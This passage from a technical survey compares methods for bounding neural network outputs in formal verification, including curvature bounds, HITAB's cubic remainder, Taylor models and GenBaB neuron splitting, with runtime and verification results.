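A comparison with CROWN on one step of the double integrator is harder to interpret. CROWN took 3.3 seconds and the curvature method took 0.04, but CROWN's bounds were tight enough to meet the tolerance with one branch, while the curvature method averaged 3.5 branches. Since the network has only 20 hidden neurons, most of the 3.3 seconds was probably software overhead.

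The method's main weakness is handling deep networks. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared its running time on randomly initialised tanh networks with those of Taylor models (discussed below) and polynomial zonotopes (sets described by polynomials in bounded parameters).

| Hidden layers | Curvature | Taylor models | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 1.9 s | 0.05 s | 0.01 s |
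| 3 | 47.5 s | 0.13 s | 0.17 s |

This is partly because the curvature method keeps splitting until it reaches a tolerance of 0.01, while the other two have no target accuracy. But its running time also grows by a factor of 25 to 40 with each layer. This is consistent with K growing rapidly with depth, since a larger K requires smaller boxes.

### HITAB and the cubic remainder

The curvature bound uses the same K for every box, or at best a local K, even though a program can compute the exact Hessian at the centre of each box. HITAB, which Entesari and Fazlyab introduced in May 2026, combines that Hessian with a Lipschitz constant T of the Hessian, so that ‖H(x) − H(y)‖ ≤ T‖x − y‖. At distance s from the centre, the second derivative along any direction differs from its value at the centre by at most Ts. Integrating this twice gives

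J(x₀ + δ) ≤ J₀ + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x₀)δ + (T/6)‖δ‖³.

For a ball of radius ε, HITAB bounds each term separately:

J₀ + ‖g‖ε + ½λε² + (T/6)ε³,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H(x₀), or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. This is at most the curvature bound when

ε ≤ 3(K − λ) / T.

HITAB therefore helps most when the curvature at the centre is well below K and the Hessian changes slowly.

In the one-dimensional example, T = 16. On the piece from −0.5 to −0.25, the curvature bound is 0.309 and HITAB's is 0.290. The formula doesn't account for J's downward curvature there because it sets λ to 0. Maximising the full cubic expression instead gives 0.268, close to the true maximum of 0.2664.

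More generally, the formula adds the steepest slope to the largest upward curvature, although the two may occur in different directions. Its error can therefore shrink only with the square of the radius, even though the remainder is cubic. Entesari and Fazlyab tried tighter numerical maximisation and found that the extra computation brought modest gains.

For a box, the quadratic term becomes ½n times the largest eigenvalue of DH(x₀)D (again using 0 if the eigenvalue is negative), where D is the diagonal matrix of half-widths. The resulting cubic bound can be looser than the curvature bound for long, thin boxes. If the half-widths are 1 and 0.1 and H(x₀) = K·I, the quadratic term is K, while the corresponding term in the curvature bound is 0.505K. HITAB computes the Lipschitz, curvature and cubic bounds for each box and keeps the smallest, so including the cubic bound never loosens the result.

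### Bounding how fast the Hessian changes

HITAB computes T layer by layer. For functions of one variable, the third derivative of a composition is

(f∘g)''' = f'''(g')³ + 3f''g'g'' + f'g'''.

The recursion bounds the same kinds of terms. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the largest absolute values of σ', σ'' and σ''', which are 1, 0.770 and 2 for tanh. For the map from the input to the previous layer's outputs, let L be a Lipschitz constant and C a Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian. For neuron i in that layer, let cᵢ be a curvature bound and Tᵢ a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. A neuron j in the next layer, with input weights wⱼ, then has

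Tⱼ = b₃‖wⱼ‖³L³ + 2b₂‖wⱼ‖²LC + Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ| (b₂‖wⱼ‖L cᵢ + b₁Tᵢ).

In the first hidden layer, L = 1 and C, cᵢ and Tᵢ are all 0, so Tⱼ = b₃‖wⱼ‖³. For tanh(tanh x), the recursion gives T = 5.78, while the true maximum of the third derivative's absolute value is 4.

The last sum adds absolute weights, so it loses cancellation between neurons in wide layers, as do the path sums in Singla and Feizi's bound. We can tighten part of it by replacing Σᵢ|wⱼᵢ|cᵢ with ‖wⱼ‖C whenever the latter is smaller, since both bound the curvature of the same weighted sum of neurons.

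### HITAB on the quadrotor

Entesari and Fazlyab compared HITAB with the curvature method on the same kind of quadrotor controller, using LipLT for both.

| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Curvature | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Curvature | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434,800 | 531 s |

HITAB needs far fewer branches, but each branch takes about 2.6 times as long at the larger tolerance and 3.6 times as long at the smaller one. For every box, the program computes a full Hessian and its largest eigenvalue without using a GPU. At a tolerance of 0.001, HITAB is 24 seconds faster overall, which is less than the variation between runs.

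The reduction in branches drops from a factor of 7.6 at the larger tolerance to 3.7 at the smaller one, although we might expect a cubic remainder to help more on the smaller boxes there. The quadratic error in HITAB's closed formula may partly explain the drop.

Better Lipschitz constants may help as much as the exact Hessian. At a tolerance of 0.001, Sharifi and Fazlyab's curvature method with LipSDP took 455 seconds, less time than HITAB took with LipLT, although the two papers may have used different computers. HITAB could also use LipSDP.

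### Stability proofs with up to eight inputs

Wei and colleagues use similar bounds to verify Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every path the system can take, which proves that the system settles at the target. Their version allows for disturbances, so the system only has to settle near the target. They represent V with a network and use branch and bound to check that V is positive and decreasing outside a small ball around the target.

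The rate of decrease depends on the gradient of V, so even a Lipschitz bound on that rate requires a bound on the Hessian of V. Wei and colleagues keep that bound small by limiting the Lipschitz constant of every layer. Their bound on the third derivative then grows quadratically with depth.

For a two-layer V, checking the decrease condition on a GPU took 13 seconds for a cart balancing a pole (four state variables), 506 seconds for a quadrotor moving in a plane (six), and 9.5 hours for a robot arm (eight). The systems differ in other ways too, but the times fit the expected exponential growth with the number of inputs.

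The solver dReal did not finish any of these three checks within 4, 6 and 12 hours respectively. α,β-CROWN stopped with numerical or internal errors, so these runs do not measure how tight its bounds are. It completed the simpler check that V is positive in 14.1 seconds on the quadrotor and 11.2 on the arm. Wei and colleagues' method took 0.8 and 9.1 seconds, even though α,β-CROWN had a slightly easier version of the problem.

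Their algorithm also reports success when its upper and lower bounds are within a tolerance of each other. That proves the condition only up to the tolerance. A strict proof requires a nonnegative lower bound.

### Taylor models built neuron by neuron

The methods above expand the whole network around one point. A Taylor model can instead start with individual neurons. It consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that the function's value lies in p(x) + I for every x in a box. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, pass such models through a network one layer at a time:

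1. Multiply the previous layer's Taylor models by the weights and add the biases.
2. Find the range of each pre-activation, and approximate the activation by a polynomial over that range, with an interval that covers the error.
3. Substitute the models from step 1 into these polynomials. Move any terms of too high a degree into the interval.

POLAR-Express can use Bernstein polynomials, which it builds from values of the activation at evenly spaced points rather than from derivatives, so the method also works for ReLU.

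The intervals can grow unnecessarily as they pass through the layers. For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing the result in an upright square makes the sides √2 times longer. Doing this twice doubles their length, although a single 90-degree rotation would leave the original square unchanged. POLAR-Express reduces this growth, called the wrapping effect, by multiplying the matrices together first and applying the product to the original interval.

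Sharifi and Fazlyab argue that expanding the whole network at once can in principle reduce wrapping. However, their bound is also loose, because K combines worst cases from different layers. In their depth experiment, the Taylor models came from Verisig 2.0, an earlier layer-by-layer tool, and were much faster to compute.

Taylor models also have an advantage when the analysis covers several time steps, because they express each later state as a function of the initial state. The polyhedra in the quadrotor test contain all reachable states but don't record which initial state leads to which later one. Wang and colleagues explain that losing this dependence can greatly overestimate the reachable set when the system is nonlinear or the initial set is large. They tested POLAR-Express on systems with up to 12 state variables and report that it was faster and tighter than six other tools, none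 of which was based on Hessian bounds.

A whole network can also be approximated without Hessians. *ReachNN* (2019) approximates the entire network with Bernstein polynomials and bounds the error. *POLAR* (2021) describes layer-by-layer methods as more efficient because they exploit the network's structure. Wang and colleagues add that these whole-network methods have to sample the input space, which limits them to a few dimensions.

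### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Splitting the input box is impractical for images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so halving every side of its box once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which splits the pre-activation intervals of neurons instead. GenBaB builds on CROWN's linear bounds and is part of α,β-CROWN.

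If a neuron's pre-activation lies between l and u, GenBaB chooses a point p between them and treats the cases [l, p] and [p, u] separately. Straight lines fit the activation more closely on each shorter interval, which tightens the bound on the output. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve that bound. It looks up p in a table of the points that give the tightest lines, which it computes once per network.

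Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 images in which each pixel could change by at most 1/255. They removed images that basic CROWN could already verify and those for which an attack succeeded. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Images left | Verified without splitting | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 100 | 16 | 24 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 100 | 27 | 39 |
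| Sine, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 65 |

Most of the gain on the transformer comes from splitting its ReLU neurons, which alone verified 63 images. On the sine network, the method for choosing which neurons to split matters most. A simpler rule, adapted from earlier work on ReLU networks, verified only 9 images, and changing only that rule raised the number to 56.

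GenBaB also verified a power-grid controller, where the condition to prove includes sines, products and squares of the network's outputs. It proved 22 of 23 cases, compared with 16 without splitting, and an attack found a counterexample to the remaining one.

These networks are far larger than those in the curvature-based searches, which have at most eight inputs. The sources contain no comparison of GenBaB with Sharifi and Fazlyab's method or HITAB on the same network, so it is unclear which is fastest on small controllers.

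Splitting a neuron's pre-activation interval tightens the limits on σ' and σ'', but the Taylor bound also requires the whole segment from the expansion point to the input to stay inside the region where those limits hold. A split in the first hidden layer preserves this property because it cuts the input region with a hyperplane. A split in a later layer cuts it along a curved surface, which can leave a non-convex region that may not contain the whole segment.
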